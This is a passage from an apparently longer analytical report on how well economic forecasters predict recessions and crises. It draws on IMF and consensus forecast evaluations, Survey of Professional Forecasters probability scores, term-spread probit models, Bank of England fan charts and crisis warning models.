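The table gives little evidence that the IMF predicts recessions earlier than private analysts do, despite its access to finance ministries and central banks. An and colleagues found that the two sources' errors had a correlation above 0.9 across all years. By the survey formula from the previous section, two forecasts with errors this highly correlated are worth about 1.05 independent ones, so a finance ministry learns little from agreement between the IMF and private analysts.

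An and colleagues also used the Diebold-Mariano test to compare the accuracy of consensus and IMF forecasts over each country's full record. For forecasts made in October of the year before the forecast year, the consensus was more accurate in 47 countries and the IMF in 16, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of the 47 and 3 of the 16. The IMF's April forecasts were more accurate than the consensus in most advanced economies.

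The private forecasters' lead in October may be due to a few extra weeks of news. *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, part of a 2014 review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, compared the IMF's autumn forecasts with the September and October consensus forecasts. The IMF was slightly more accurate than the September consensus but less accurate than the October one.

Other comparisons also found little difference between official forecasts and the consensus. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the IMF's short-term growth forecasts had little bias and were about as accurate as the consensus, but that its forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. Ahir and Loungani found that forecasts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were nearly the same as the consensus during the Great Recession.

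### Slow revisions and overreaction to news

The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that forecasters are slow to incorporate bad news, so one cut to a forecast tends to be followed by another. If they used all their information at once, nobody could predict the next revision from the last one. An and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the revision between October and the following April with the next revision, between April and October of the forecast year. After a one-point cut, the consensus fell by a further 0.35 points on average and the IMF forecast by a further 0.21. Upward revisions also tended to be followed by further upward revisions.

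Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, seem to have found the opposite. They examined IMF forecasts of 13 economic variables for up to 188 countries, in editions published between 1990 and January 2024. They defined the error as the actual value minus the forecast, and estimated

error = a + b × revision.

If forecasters respond correctly to news, b is zero; it is positive if they revise too little and negative if they revise too much. For forecasts of the following year, b was −0.32, so when the IMF raised a forecast by one point, the outcome tended to fall short of the new forecast by about a third of a point.

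Most of this overreaction is to good news. For variables where good and bad news are easy to tell apart, b was −0.41 after good news and −0.26 after bad news. From 2008 on, it was −0.56 after good news and 0.05 after bad news. By this test, the IMF's upward revisions for the year ahead have been much too large since 2008, while its downward revisions have been about the right size.

Differences between the two studies help reconcile their findings. An and colleagues looked only at growth forecasts, and at revisions made during the forecast year and in the months just before it. Aktuğ and Rezghi's main results cover many variables and forecasts one to three years ahead. The same economist could overreact to good news about the year after next and still be too slow to adjust this year's forecast.

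Averaging can also make forecasts slow to reflect news. If each of 20 analysts overreacts to news, but only a few hear any given piece of it in a given month, the average forecast will move slowly as the news spreads. Aktuğ and Rezghi point out that a small team produces the IMF's forecast for each country, so it resembles an individual forecast more than a consensus. This fits the smaller amount of smoothing that An and colleagues found at the IMF.

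For recessions, the most important difference between the two studies is how they handle errors shared across countries. Aktuğ and Rezghi's estimates adjust for each year, which removes any error that all countries had in common. If the IMF was several points too optimistic about nearly every country in 2009, most of that error drops out of their test. The test can still show whether countries with larger revisions had larger errors than other countries that year. An and colleagues adjust for differences between countries but not between years, so the shared errors stay in their results. Aktuğ and Rezghi's finding of overreaction is therefore compatible with forecasters being much too slow to see a global recession.

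Smoothing explains only part of the missed recessions. In recession years, the consensus fell by 2.8 points between the previous October and April, and was still 2.0 points too high. A user who knew about the usual smoothing could have subtracted about 1 more point (0.35 × 2.8), removing about half the remaining error. The same correction would have removed little of the error in the October forecast. The consensus had fallen by only 1 point since the previous April, so even if the same rule held, the user would have subtracted about 0.4 points from an error of 4.8.

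When An and colleagues allowed recession years to differ from others, they found no clear evidence of smoothing in recession years. But forecasts for those years fell by an extra 1.6 points between April and October, regardless of earlier revisions. Forecasters could not have used this pattern at the time, because they did not yet know which years would be recessions.

### Why forecasters miss recessions

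An and colleagues leave open whether forecasters fail to predict recessions because they lack the information, lack the incentive, or cling to their old views. Their data and the other evaluations allow a rough test of these explanations.

Late data probably account for many of the misses during the recession year itself. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco letter, forecasters in most countries have a settled figure for the previous year's growth by April and about half a year of new data by October. Statistics are usually worse in poorer countries, where the late forecasts were also less accurate. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that forecasts made in October of a recession year had a median error of 3.6 points for low-income countries and 0.2 points for advanced ones. Forecasters in rich countries also have trouble recognizing that a recession has begun. Ahir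 and Loungani recount that in August 1990, a month into a US recession, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that people who thought one had begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong". But better data on the present would not have been enough to predict most recessions a year ahead, because output had usually not started to fall.

Some recessions follow shocks that no economist could have predicted. The consensus forecast for US growth in 1991 stayed above 2 percent until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Covid-19 is the clearest example, because doctors had not yet identified it when forecasters published their predictions for 2020 in autumn 2019. Missing the 2020 recession is therefore very weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Aktuğ and Rezghi include the pandemic years in their data, but they measure forecast errors and revisions and do not count how often forecasters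 predicted recessions.

Shocks cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasts usually decline gradually. The consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 fell gradually over two years, from about 3 percent in January 2008 to about −3 percent. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern hardly changed. Forecasters also failed to use some of the information they had. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF could have predicted part of its errors for other countries from existing forecasts for the United States, Germany and China.

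There is better evidence that forecasters expect economies to return quickly to normal. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) found that growth forecasts made a year ahead for 78 economies cluster around the average growth rate. An and colleagues checked whether forecasters also miss booms, using 175 cases in which a country's annual growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. The forecasts started near the average and rose too slowly, and even in December of the boom year they were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

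The missed booms count against the idea that a dislike of bad news alone explains the errors, since few clients or governments would object to a forecast of rapid growth. They are weaker evidence of poor judgment, because even a perfect forecaster looks bad in years picked for their extreme outcomes. Forecasters foresee little of either a boom or a recession a year ahead.

Long recessions provide a stronger test, because by October forecasters usually recognized that the current year was a recession. An and colleagues' appendix lists 47 recessions that directly followed another recession year in the same country, such as Greece's from 2009 to 2013. Yet the consensus predicted only 14 recessions of any kind in October of the year before, so it must have wrongly predicted growth for at least 33 of these 47.

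In an example from the San Francisco letter, forecasters recognized during 1991 that Britain was in recession but continued to predict a normal year for 1992. They changed their minds only in the middle of 1992, which was also a year of recession. The habit of predicting a return to normal makes forecasters look skilled at predicting recoveries. For industrialized countries, the average growth forecast made in April of the year before a recovery was 2.1 percent, and actual growth was 2 percent. For recessions, the error in forecasts made equally far ahead was 3.5 percentage points. Most recessions in these countries lasted less than a year, so predicting a return to normal usually worked.

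The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF's spring forecasts for the following year had a median error of zero in years without a recession and −6.3 points in recession years. If 12 percent of years are recessions, errors of this size would make the forecasts about 0.75 points too high on average. This is close to the average error of −0.76 points in Aktuğ and Rezghi's data for growth one year ahead. The IMF seems to predict growth on the assumption that nothing will go badly wrong. A forecast that accounted for the probability of a recession would be slightly too low in most years.

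Economists often blame this pattern on models that always return to a steady state. Models can be only part of the cause at the IMF, because its forecasts rely mainly on the judgment of the economists assigned to each country (Freedman 2014, *An Evaluation of Commissioned Studies Assessing the Accuracy of IMF Forecasts*). Models serve partly as a cross-check. The economists may expect a return to normal even without a model.

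Forecasters also copy one another. The San Francisco letter cites a study by Gallo, Granger and Jeon of three countries, including the United States, which found that the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasts. For IMF economists, agreeing with other institutions is the easiest way to avoid scrutiny, because their reviewers compare each forecast with those of other institutions and ask for a justification if it differs. Herding can keep a lone pessimist quiet and delay a change in the consensus. But it does not explain why the consensus starts near average growth, and forecasters who read the same data would produce similar numbers even without copying.

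The IMF Independent Evaluation Office suggests that its economists may also fear the embarrassment of predicting a recession that never comes. The private forecaster Gary Shilling said more bluntly that most economists "are paid to be cheerleaders". A strong fear of false alarms would lead forecasters to call a recession only when they were nearly certain, but their early calls do not look that cautious. Fewer than half proved right (5 of 13 for the consensus and 6 of 20 for the IMF in April of the year before), and growth in the false alarms exceeded the forecasts by more than 3 percentage points on average. These numbers are small, and the two sources probably made some of the same calls.

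Aktuğ and Rezghi think concern for reputation may improve forecasts in bad times. In their model, errors hurt a forecaster's reputation more when the economy is weak, so the forecaster is more attentive and overreacts less. This fits their finding that overreaction is weaker after a year of falling output, although they did not measure attention directly.

Official forecasters may also hold back because predicting a recession might cause one. Businesses that believe an IMF recession forecast could cancel investments, a risk the IMF Independent Evaluation Office mentions. But private analysts miss about as many recessions, even though a single analyst has much less power to start one. Beaudry and Willems, cited by Aktuğ and Rezghi, found that overoptimistic IMF growth forecasts can also lead to short-run contractions.

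The similar records of private and official forecasters count against most explanations based on incentives. Banks face pressure from clients, and the IMF faces it from governments and markets. If one of these pressures were the main cause of the errors, the group that did not face it should have done noticeably better. The pressures could still matter if the two groups copy each other or if different incentives produce similar caution. Weak advance information and forecasters' tendency to expect a return to normal explain more of the record, because they apply to both groups and to booms as well as recessions.

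The IMF could also learn more from its mistakes. Only half of the country economists who answered the Independent Evaluation Office's survey said that anyone had analyzed past forecast errors during their time in the job. The office also found that more experienced economists made smaller errors from 2007 to 2011, but that some of their knowledge was lost when they handed a country over to another economist.

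### Forecasts for IMF borrowers

The IMF has a more direct interest in the forecasts for countries that borrow from it. A country expected to grow quickly looks better able to repay its debts. As Daily FT's *IMF too optimistic on growth before big bailouts* explains, optimistic forecasts could let the IMF make very large loans to countries such as Greece and Ukraine while complying with its own rules on sustainable debt.

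The IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined the forecasts for 103 lending programs from 2002 to 2011. It found that short-term growth forecasts were significantly too optimistic only for "exceptional access" programs, in which a country borrows more than the normal limit. Forecasts for other programs were either too pessimistic or showed no significant bias. The exceptional access programs were a minority, but they accounted for more than 80 percent of the money the IMF paid out. Many earlier studies had found IMF forecasts for borrowers too optimistic, according to a background paper for the review, *IMF Forecasts in the Context of Program Countries* (Luna, 2014).

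The optimism usually shrank or reversed at the first review, about three months into a program. This timing is consistent with political pressure that was strongest while the IMF was deciding whether to lend, but also with economists honestly underestimating a crisis and correcting their forecasts when new figures arrived.

Aktuğ and Rezghi found less overreaction to good news when a country was in an IMF program than when it was not, but the difference was statistically significant only for forecasts two or more years ahead, and only weakly significant at three years. They suggest that IMF economists pay closer attention to borrowers because mistakes there have more serious consequences. They also compared types of program but did not separate out the exceptional-access ones, so they could easily have missed optimism in the forecasts for a few very large loans.

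Political pressure may well have raised the forecasts for some of the IMF's biggest borrowers, but it cannot explain most of the missed recessions. More than half of the 153 recessions in An and colleagues' data were in advanced economies, few of which were borrowing from the IMF. Private analysts, who had no loans to approve, missed nearly as many recessions as the IMF did.

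## Recession probabilities and forecast ranges

Participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) estimate the probability that GDP will fall. These estimates show how likely they thought a recession was, which growth forecasts do not, and there are enough of them to score for accuracy.

### The record of the Survey of Professional Forecasters

Lahiri and Wang scored the panel's average probabilities from late 1968 to mid-2004. GDP fell in 20 quarters of that period, across six separate episodes. Their benchmark was the base rate of 14 percent. The skill score in the table is 1 minus the panel's Brier score divided by the benchmark's, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who only matches the base rate's accuracy gets 0.

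| Quarters ahead | Brier score | Skill score | Average probability when GDP fell | Average probability when GDP did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.077 | 0.36 | 56% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.19 | 39% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.06 | 26% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.00 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.127 | −0.05 | 18% | 18% |

(The paper's text gives a Brier score of 0.103 for two quarters ahead, but its tables give 0.115, which fits the skill score.)

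The panel's forecasts are informative for the current quarter and the next one, only slightly informative two quarters ahead, and uninformative four quarters ahead. A year in advance, the panel put the probability of a decline at 18 percent both for quarters in which the economy shrank and for quarters in which it grew.

The loss of information matters most to someone who has to act on the forecasts. Suppose a firm wants to be warned of 90 percent of declines. With forecasts for the next quarter, it would raise the alarm whenever the probability reached about 24 percent. Over the whole period it would get 18 hits and 23 false alarms, which many firms could tolerate. With forecasts for two quarters ahead, it would have to raise the alarm at 13 percent, and would get 18 hits and 77 false alarms. With forecasts for four quarters ahead, it would get a false alarm in 91 percent of the quarters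 without a decline.

The base rate is a slightly unfair benchmark, since nobody knew in 1968 that GDP would fall in 14 percent of the quarters to come. The panel did much better than a forecaster who assumed that future quarters would repeat the latest one. But changing the benchmark doesn't make the four-quarter forecasts useful, because they were the same on average whether or not a decline followed.

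Studies disagree about whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Lahiri and Wang grouped the forecasts by stated probability, and forecasts at all five distances passed their test. The useless long-range forecasts passed more comfortably than the short-range ones. Galbraith and van Norden (2008), in *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts*, instead fitted a smooth curve through all the forecasts, which makes better use of a small sample. They found strong evidence that professional recession forecasts were miscalibrated. *Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies* (2013), the later version of Lahiri and Wang's study, also reports a lack of calibration and finds significant skill only up to two quarters ahead.

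The earlier version reports hit and false alarm rates in enough detail to calculate how often GDP fell after forecasts of different sizes. Each cell below gives the number of quarters in which GDP fell, out of all quarters with a forecast in that range.

| Stated probability | Current quarter | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 95 | 1 of 78 | 3 of 60 | 4 of 45 | 5 of 44 |
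| 15–25% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 26 | 7 of 53 | 11 of 76 | 10 of 69 |
| 25–35% | 4 of 12 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 5 of 15 | 4 of 22 |
| 35% or more | 14 of 26 | 10 of 22 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 4 | no forecasts |

The panel mostly erred by overestimating the risk of a decline. Its current-quarter probabilities implied about 28 declines, eight more than occurred. If quarters were independent, chance would typically shift the count by about four, so a gap of eight would suggest bias. But declines come in runs, so chance could more easily produce a gap that large, and six episodes are too few to tell whether the panel was biased.

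In the United States, at least, forecasters slightly overestimate the probability of economic declines on average. They miss recessions because they cannot tell a year ahead which quarters are more likely to see a decline, and correcting their calibration would not help with that.

Lahiri and Wang suggest several reasons why the panel's skill fades so quickly. Reliable signs of a recession may not exist more than two quarters ahead. Forecasters also learn slowly from their mistakes, because the government publishes GDP figures late and then revises them repeatedly. And a government that expects a recession may prevent it, so a forecast that was reasonable when made would turn out wrong.

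In half of the quarters in which GDP fell, the panel put the probability of a decline below about 50 percent, even though the quarter had already begun. The probabilities also varied a good deal among quarters with the same outcome. Lahiri and Wang attribute 61 percent of the variance in the current-quarter forecasts to this variation, and practically all of the variance in the forecasts made four quarters ahead. They conclude that the panelists were partly responding to news unrelated to whether output would fall.

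### Turning an interest-rate spread into a probability

The best-known alternative to the forecasters' predictions is a model that uses very few variables, starting with the term spread, which is usually the interest rate on ten-year government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. The ten-year rate depends on what investors expect short-term rates to be over the decade, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money. Investors who expect a recession also expect the central bank to cut short-term rates, so the ten-year rate can fall below the three-month rate. Economists call this an inverted yield curve.

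A probit model turns the spread into a probability:

P(recession 12 months later) = Φ(a + b × spread),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Whatever the spread, the result is between 0 and 1. Economists choose the values of a and b that make the recorded history of recessions most probable, which is the same as giving the model the best possible log score on past data. The value of b is negative, since a lower spread means a higher risk.

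With illustrative values of a = −0.5 and b = −0.6, a normal spread of 2 percentage points gives a recession probability of Φ(−1.7), or 4 percent. The probability rises to 31 percent at a spread of zero and 66 percent at an inversion of 1.5 points. A yes-or-no warning also requires a threshold, which researchers often set between 33 and 40 percent.

Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, fitted a model of this kind to US data from 1960 to 2018, adding the level of the short-term rate. With a threshold of 33 percent, the model catches every recession since 1960 except the one caused by the pandemic. This record is not comparable with the SPF's much weaker one at the same distance, because the model was fitted to data that included the recessions it catches, while the SPF panelists had to forecast recessions that had not happened yet.

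A fairer test came after 2018. The US yield curve inverted strongly in 2022, and models fitted to earlier data gave a high probability of recession in 2023–24, but none followed. When Chinn refitted the model with the recent years included, it still gave a false alarm for 2024 and no longer caught the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. A standard measure of the model's fit fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The long inversion without a recession probably weakened the estimated link between the two, which lowered the probabilities for those three earlier recessions below the threshold. The model's earlier record was not strong evidence of its reliability, since one new episode could change the results this much.

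Chinn and the economist Laurent Ferrara looked for explanations in a paper called "Missing Recessions". According to a summary on Chinn's blog, Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), they considered whether the economy had changed since 2020, whether the term premium had distorted the spread, and whether the model lacked an important variable. Allowing for the term premium hardly helped. Adding expected changes in unemployment improved the fit for the United States. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, removed the false alarm. The reasoning is that high interest rates do less damage when these payments are small relative to income.

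Other countries provide a check on this explanation. In Germany, where the curve inverted in December 2022, a simple spread model implied a 70 percent chance of recession, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). With a 40 percent threshold, the model caught every recession except that of 2020, but gave a false alarm for 2024. Adding expected unemployment did not remove the false alarm, but adding the debt service ratio did.

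The results for Canada are less encouraging. Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that the model fitted to pre-pandemic data missed the 2008 recession and gave a false alarm for 2024. Adding the debt service ratio did not remove this false alarm. Including the term premium did, but that version used a much shorter run of data.

The United States has had only nine recessions since 1960, so a researcher who tries several extra variables has a good chance of finding one that separates 2024 from the earlier inversions. The debt service ratio is more credible than most because Claudio Borio and colleagues had already argued for it in 2020, before the model failed, but it worked in only two of the three countries. The three false alarms are also closer to one piece of evidence than to three, since central banks in these countries were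 raising rates at about the same time to fight the same wave of inflation.

A false alarm may also be due to chance. Even if a 70 percent recession forecast is correct, there is a 30 percent chance of no recession, so a single false alarm is not enough to distinguish bad luck from a bad model.

The German forecast may not have failed. Econbrowser quotes an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kemp that describes "a pronounced recession during 2023–24" in Germany, but neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor ECRI, a private institute that dates recessions in many countries, has declared one. Researchers use at least three sets of recession dates for Canada, so a model's record there depends partly on which set they pick.

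### The warnings of 2022 to 2026

Warnings about the US economy are confusing because some are about a single quarter of falling GDP and others are about a recession. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) estimate the chance that GDP will fall in a given quarter. Most press surveys cover the chance of a recession within the next 12 months, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides afterwards whether there was one. GDP fell in the first quarter of 2022 and, on the figures published at the time, in the second, but the NBER never declared a recession.

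The NBER also takes a long time to declare a recession. It did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Anyone who scores a forecast soon after the forecast period ends is therefore relying on a provisional answer.

The Wall Street Journal regularly asks several dozen economists for the probability of a recession in the next 12 months. Their average estimate has changed as follows.

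| Survey | Average probability of recession within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Peak in 2022–23 | about 61% |
| April 2025 | 45% |
| January 2026 | 27% |
| April 2026 | 33% |
| July 2026 | 25% |
| October 2026 | 24% |

No recession followed the warnings of 2022–23. The 45 percent estimate of April 2025 came after President Trump announced large new tariffs, and no recession seems to have followed that either. Bankrate's *The U.S. economy is slowing* (2025) reported that economists in a separate survey that autumn put the chance of a recession by September 2026 at 39 percent, up from 35 percent a quarter earlier. That period has now ended. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026 and there were signs of rapid growth in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Why economists think higher bond yields are here to stay*. The NBER could still find that a recession began before then, but these figures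 make it unlikely.

If no recession follows a forecast of 45 percent, that is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. Suppose a rival forecaster had put the chance at 15 percent. The chance of no recession was 55 percent if the survey was right and 85 percent if the rival was right. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now put the probability that the survey was right at 0.55/(0.55 + 0.85), or 39 percent, a small drop from 50 percent.

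Two unfulfilled warnings are somewhat stronger evidence than one. If the forecasts of 61 percent and 45 percent were both correct, and the two cases were independent, the chance of avoiding a recession both times was 0.39 × 0.55, or 21 percent. If a rival forecast of 15 percent each time was correct, that chance was 72 percent. The evidence therefore favors the rival forecast by a little over three to one. Bankrate's forecast adds less evidence than another independent case would, because its window overlaps with that of the April 2025 survey.

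Besides its false alarms, the survey has given high probabilities to real recessions. Asia Today's *이란전쟁에도 미 성장률 2.1%…물가 3.4%에 연준 금리 연말까지 동결 전망* (2026), a Korean account of the July 2026 survey, reports that the average probability reached about 98 percent in the financial crisis of 2008–09 and about 94 percent in the pandemic of 2020. Those peaks were correct but came when the recessions were already under way, too late to be much use. This fits the SPF's record of having most skill in the current quarter.

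The April 2025 forecast is also hard to judge because the government paused many of the new tariffs that same month. If economists gave a 45 percent chance of recession on the assumption that the tariffs would stay, the outcome did not test their judgment. The pause was part of what they should have forecast if they were supposed to allow for a change of policy. It is unclear from the survey's single number which question each economist was answering.

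The next shock came when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passes. Oil rose from $67 a barrel on the eve of the war to $113 in April. The average recession probability in the Wall Street Journal survey rose only from 27 percent in January to 33 percent in April.

Economists in the April survey also estimated what oil price would make a recession more likely than not. Their average estimate was $146 a barrel, according to *Ekonomistler ikiye ayrıldı*, a Turkish news report, but individual estimates ranged from $95 to $225. They disagreed even more about how long the price would have to stay high, with answers from 4 to 55 weeks. The average recession probability of 33 percent does not show how much the economists disagreed. The most pessimistic, Amy Crews Cutts, put the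 probability at 85 percent.

These conditional answers are hard to score. Oil at $113 was well below the average threshold, and after a ceasefire in June it fell to $69 by early July. An economist who believed that $146 oil would cause a recession still doesn't know whether that belief was right. The 33 percent forecast can't be scored yet either, because it covers the period to April 2027.

The SPF probabilities for 2026 show how little the long-range estimates change. The first-quarter figures come from EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2026), a blog post on the release. The rest come from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) and its third-quarter release.

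| Survey | Current quarter | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2026 | 17.8% | 20.9% | 21.9% | 22.7% | 23.6% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 17.9% | 25.1% | 24.5% | 25.7% | 23.0% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

The panel's probability for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 21.9 percent to 25.1 percent after the strait closed, then fell to 13.3 percent once that quarter had begun. The previous year, the panel had similarly lowered its probability for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 29.6 to 22.9 percent between one survey and the next, according to the Philadelphia Fed. By contrast, its probability for four quarters ahead stayed between 20.8 and 23.6 percent through a war, an oil shock and a ceasefire.

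Between 1968 and 2004, GDP fell in 14 of the 91 quarters for which the panel, a year in advance, had put the chance of a decline at 15 to 35 percent. That is 15 percent of them, practically the base rate. A 21 percent forecast for a quarter one year away is therefore little reason to think the risk is unusually high. A 25 percent forecast for the next quarter deserves more attention, because next-quarter forecasts around that level have been much better at distinguishing quarters when GDP fell from quarters when it didn't.

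It would also be a mistake to read the SPF's quarterly figures as probabilities of recession. In the third-quarter survey, the panel gave between 13.3 and 22.0 percent to each of the four quarters from mid-2026 to mid-2027. If the quarters were independent, the chance of at least one decline would be

1 − (0.867 × 0.800 × 0.785 × 0.780) = 58 percent.

If bad quarters occurred together as often as the stated probabilities allow, the chance would be only 22 percent. The true chance presumably lies between the two estimates. Economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession over roughly the same period at 25 percent. The two surveys could agree closely or differ widely, depending on how strongly bad quarters cluster, and neither includes a question that would settle this.

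### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts of inflation since 1993 and of GDP growth since 1997, both measured over four quarters. Each chart is based on a formula with three parameters, so anyone can work out the probability that growth will fall below a chosen level.

The formula joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. The three parameters set the most likely value, the width, and how lopsided the curve is. If μ is the most likely value, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the left and right halves, then the probability of an outcome below some level t that is lower than μ is

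P(outcome below t) = 2σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) × Φ((t − μ)/σ₁).

Two forecasts with the same most likely growth rate of 2 percent can imply different chances of falling output. If both halves of the distribution have a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance is 9 percent. If the left half has a standard deviation of 2 and the right half 1, it is 21 percent. Newspapers would report both as forecasts of 2 percent growth, but the weight the Bank puts on the left side matters a great deal to anyone worried about a recession.

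In *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, Galbraith and van Norden (2009) tested the charts published up to the second quarter of 2008. They calculated from each chart the probability that growth would be below 2.5 percent and the probability that inflation would not exceed the Bank's target, then compared these probabilities with the outcomes.

The table gives their results for charts that assume interest rates will follow market expectations. The columns headed "typical gap" give the square root of the calibration error, in percentage points. A gap of 30 would mean, for example, that events the Bank put at 60 percent happened 30 or 90 percent of the time. The researchers rescaled resolution so that its highest possible value is 1.

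| Quarters ahead | Typical gap, growth | Typical gap, inflation | Resolution, growth | Resolution, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 29 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 33 | 13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The inflation forecasts were good at short range and kept some value for two years. The growth forecasts in this set of charts were poor at every range, with resolution that the researchers could not statistically distinguish from zero. In a parallel set that assumed constant interest rates, growth forecasts showed some resolution for the current quarter and the next, but the researchers could not confirm any beyond that. The SPF's probabilities lose their value after about two quarters, so British central bankers and American private forecasters seem to face a similar limit.

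The smaller calibration gap for growth two years ahead is not evidence of skill, because the Bank's probabilities that far ahead stay in the middle of the scale. A forecaster who knows nothing about the particular year can still be roughly right on average by giving probabilities in that range.

The most striking errors came when the Bank was confident that growth would be weak. When its charts implied a probability above about 80 percent that growth would be below 2.5 percent, growth that low was uncommon. Data revisions may explain part of this, because Galbraith and van Norden judged the forecasts against figures available in mid-2008, while the Bank had worked from early estimates that statisticians later changed. An earlier study by Elder and colleagues at the Bank had examined how revisions contribute to forecast errors, and the Bank widened its growth ranges as a result. Dowd tested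 the growth charts in 2008 and found that how well the longer-range forecasts perform depends on which set of figures the evaluator uses.

Galbraith and van Norden tested the whole range of the Bank's growth forecasts. If the ranges are right, one outcome in ten should land in the lowest tenth of its forecast and one in ten in the highest. They found too few outcomes in the lowest tenth at almost every forecast horizon, and too few in the highest tenth at longer horizons as well. Taken at face value, this means that the Bank's long-range forecast ranges were too wide. Similarly, Wallis and Clements had earlier found that the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts gave too much probability to high inflation.

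The financial crisis reversed that verdict within a year. The Bank said in August 2009 that its forecasts from early 2008 had given no significant probability to the growth and inflation that followed. It then widened its ranges for growth and tilted them downward. Before the crisis, it had often used symmetric ranges, which treat a slump and an equally large boom as equally likely.

The earlier tests were not wrong, but they used data from a short and unusually calm period. Britain had no recession between the first growth chart in 1997 and early 2008. The Bank made about 40 quarterly forecasts in that time, but they overlap, so they are equivalent to only about ten separate years. Even if the ranges were exactly right, there would be a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that no outcome would fall in the lowest tenth in ten independent years. The absence of bad years was therefore very weak evidence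 that the Bank was exaggerating the risk of one.

The 2.5 percent threshold has a similar limitation. It is close to average growth, so the results mostly concern the middle of the Bank's range and provide little evidence about its estimates of a deep recession. Galbraith and van Norden point out that their method would work equally well with a lower threshold, but that the record held "essentially a single realization" of a downturn as severe as the one in late 2008. That slump is enough to show that the Bank's lower range was too narrow in early 2008, but not to show whether the wider range that replaced it gives the right probability of another.

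## Forecasts of financial crises, wars and state collapse

Banking crises, civil wars and government collapses are several times rarer than recessions. Forecasters in these fields build warning models that identify countries at unusually high risk, and they seldom try to predict the date of the next event.

### How a warning model works

A warning model starts with indicators that looked unusual before past crises, such as rapid growth in lending or shrinking foreign reserves. A formula combines them into a score for each country and year, and the model raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The formula can be estimated from past data, but someone has to choose the threshold, because lowering it catches more crises and also produces more false alarms.

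Suppose crises begin in 4 percent of country-years. A model catches 80 percent of them and raises false alarms in 20 percent of the other years. In 1,000 country-years there will be 40 crises, of which the model catches 32, and 960 quiet years, in which it raises 192 false alarms. A crisis follows only 32 of the 224 alarms, or one in seven. The same result comes from multiplying the odds of a crisis by the ratio of the two rates:

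4/96 × 80/20 = 1/6, or one crisis for every six false alarms.

Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. The table is based on the assumption that the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one before crises and one in quiet years.

| Threshold | Crises caught | Quiet years with a false alarm | Alarms that a crisis follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 5% | 31% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 14% |
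| Low | 95% | 48% | 8% |

Like Finley's tornado forecasts, the model with the middle threshold is right less often than a forecast that never predicts a crisis (80 percent of country-years against 96), but its alarms are still useful. The estimated risk rises from 4 percent to 14 percent when there is an alarm and falls to 1 percent when there is none. A finance ministry should act on an alarm if the precaution costs less than a seventh of the loss it would prevent. Asking banks to hold more capital may meet that condition, but a drastic measure like freezing bank lending probably would not.

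Researchers often summarize the whole trade-off with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen crisis case scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.88. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it can make a model look more useful than it is in practice. If crises began in 1 percent of country-years instead of 4 percent, the AUC would still be 0.88, but a crisis would follow only one alarm in 26 at the middle threshold.

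### Warning signs before the crisis of 2008

Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested whether the dozens of warning signs economists had proposed before 2008 could explain which countries the crisis hit. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, they measured how badly 107 countries suffered by combining changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008. They then looked for links with more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including financial conditions and regulation, house and share prices, foreign reserves, economic policy and geography. Most of the commonly cited causes had no detectable link to where the crisis struck.

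Rose and Spiegel had an easier task than forecasting, because they already knew that a crisis had happened and when, and they could fit their model to the results. A real warning system also has to get the timing right, so they doubt that such systems are accurate.

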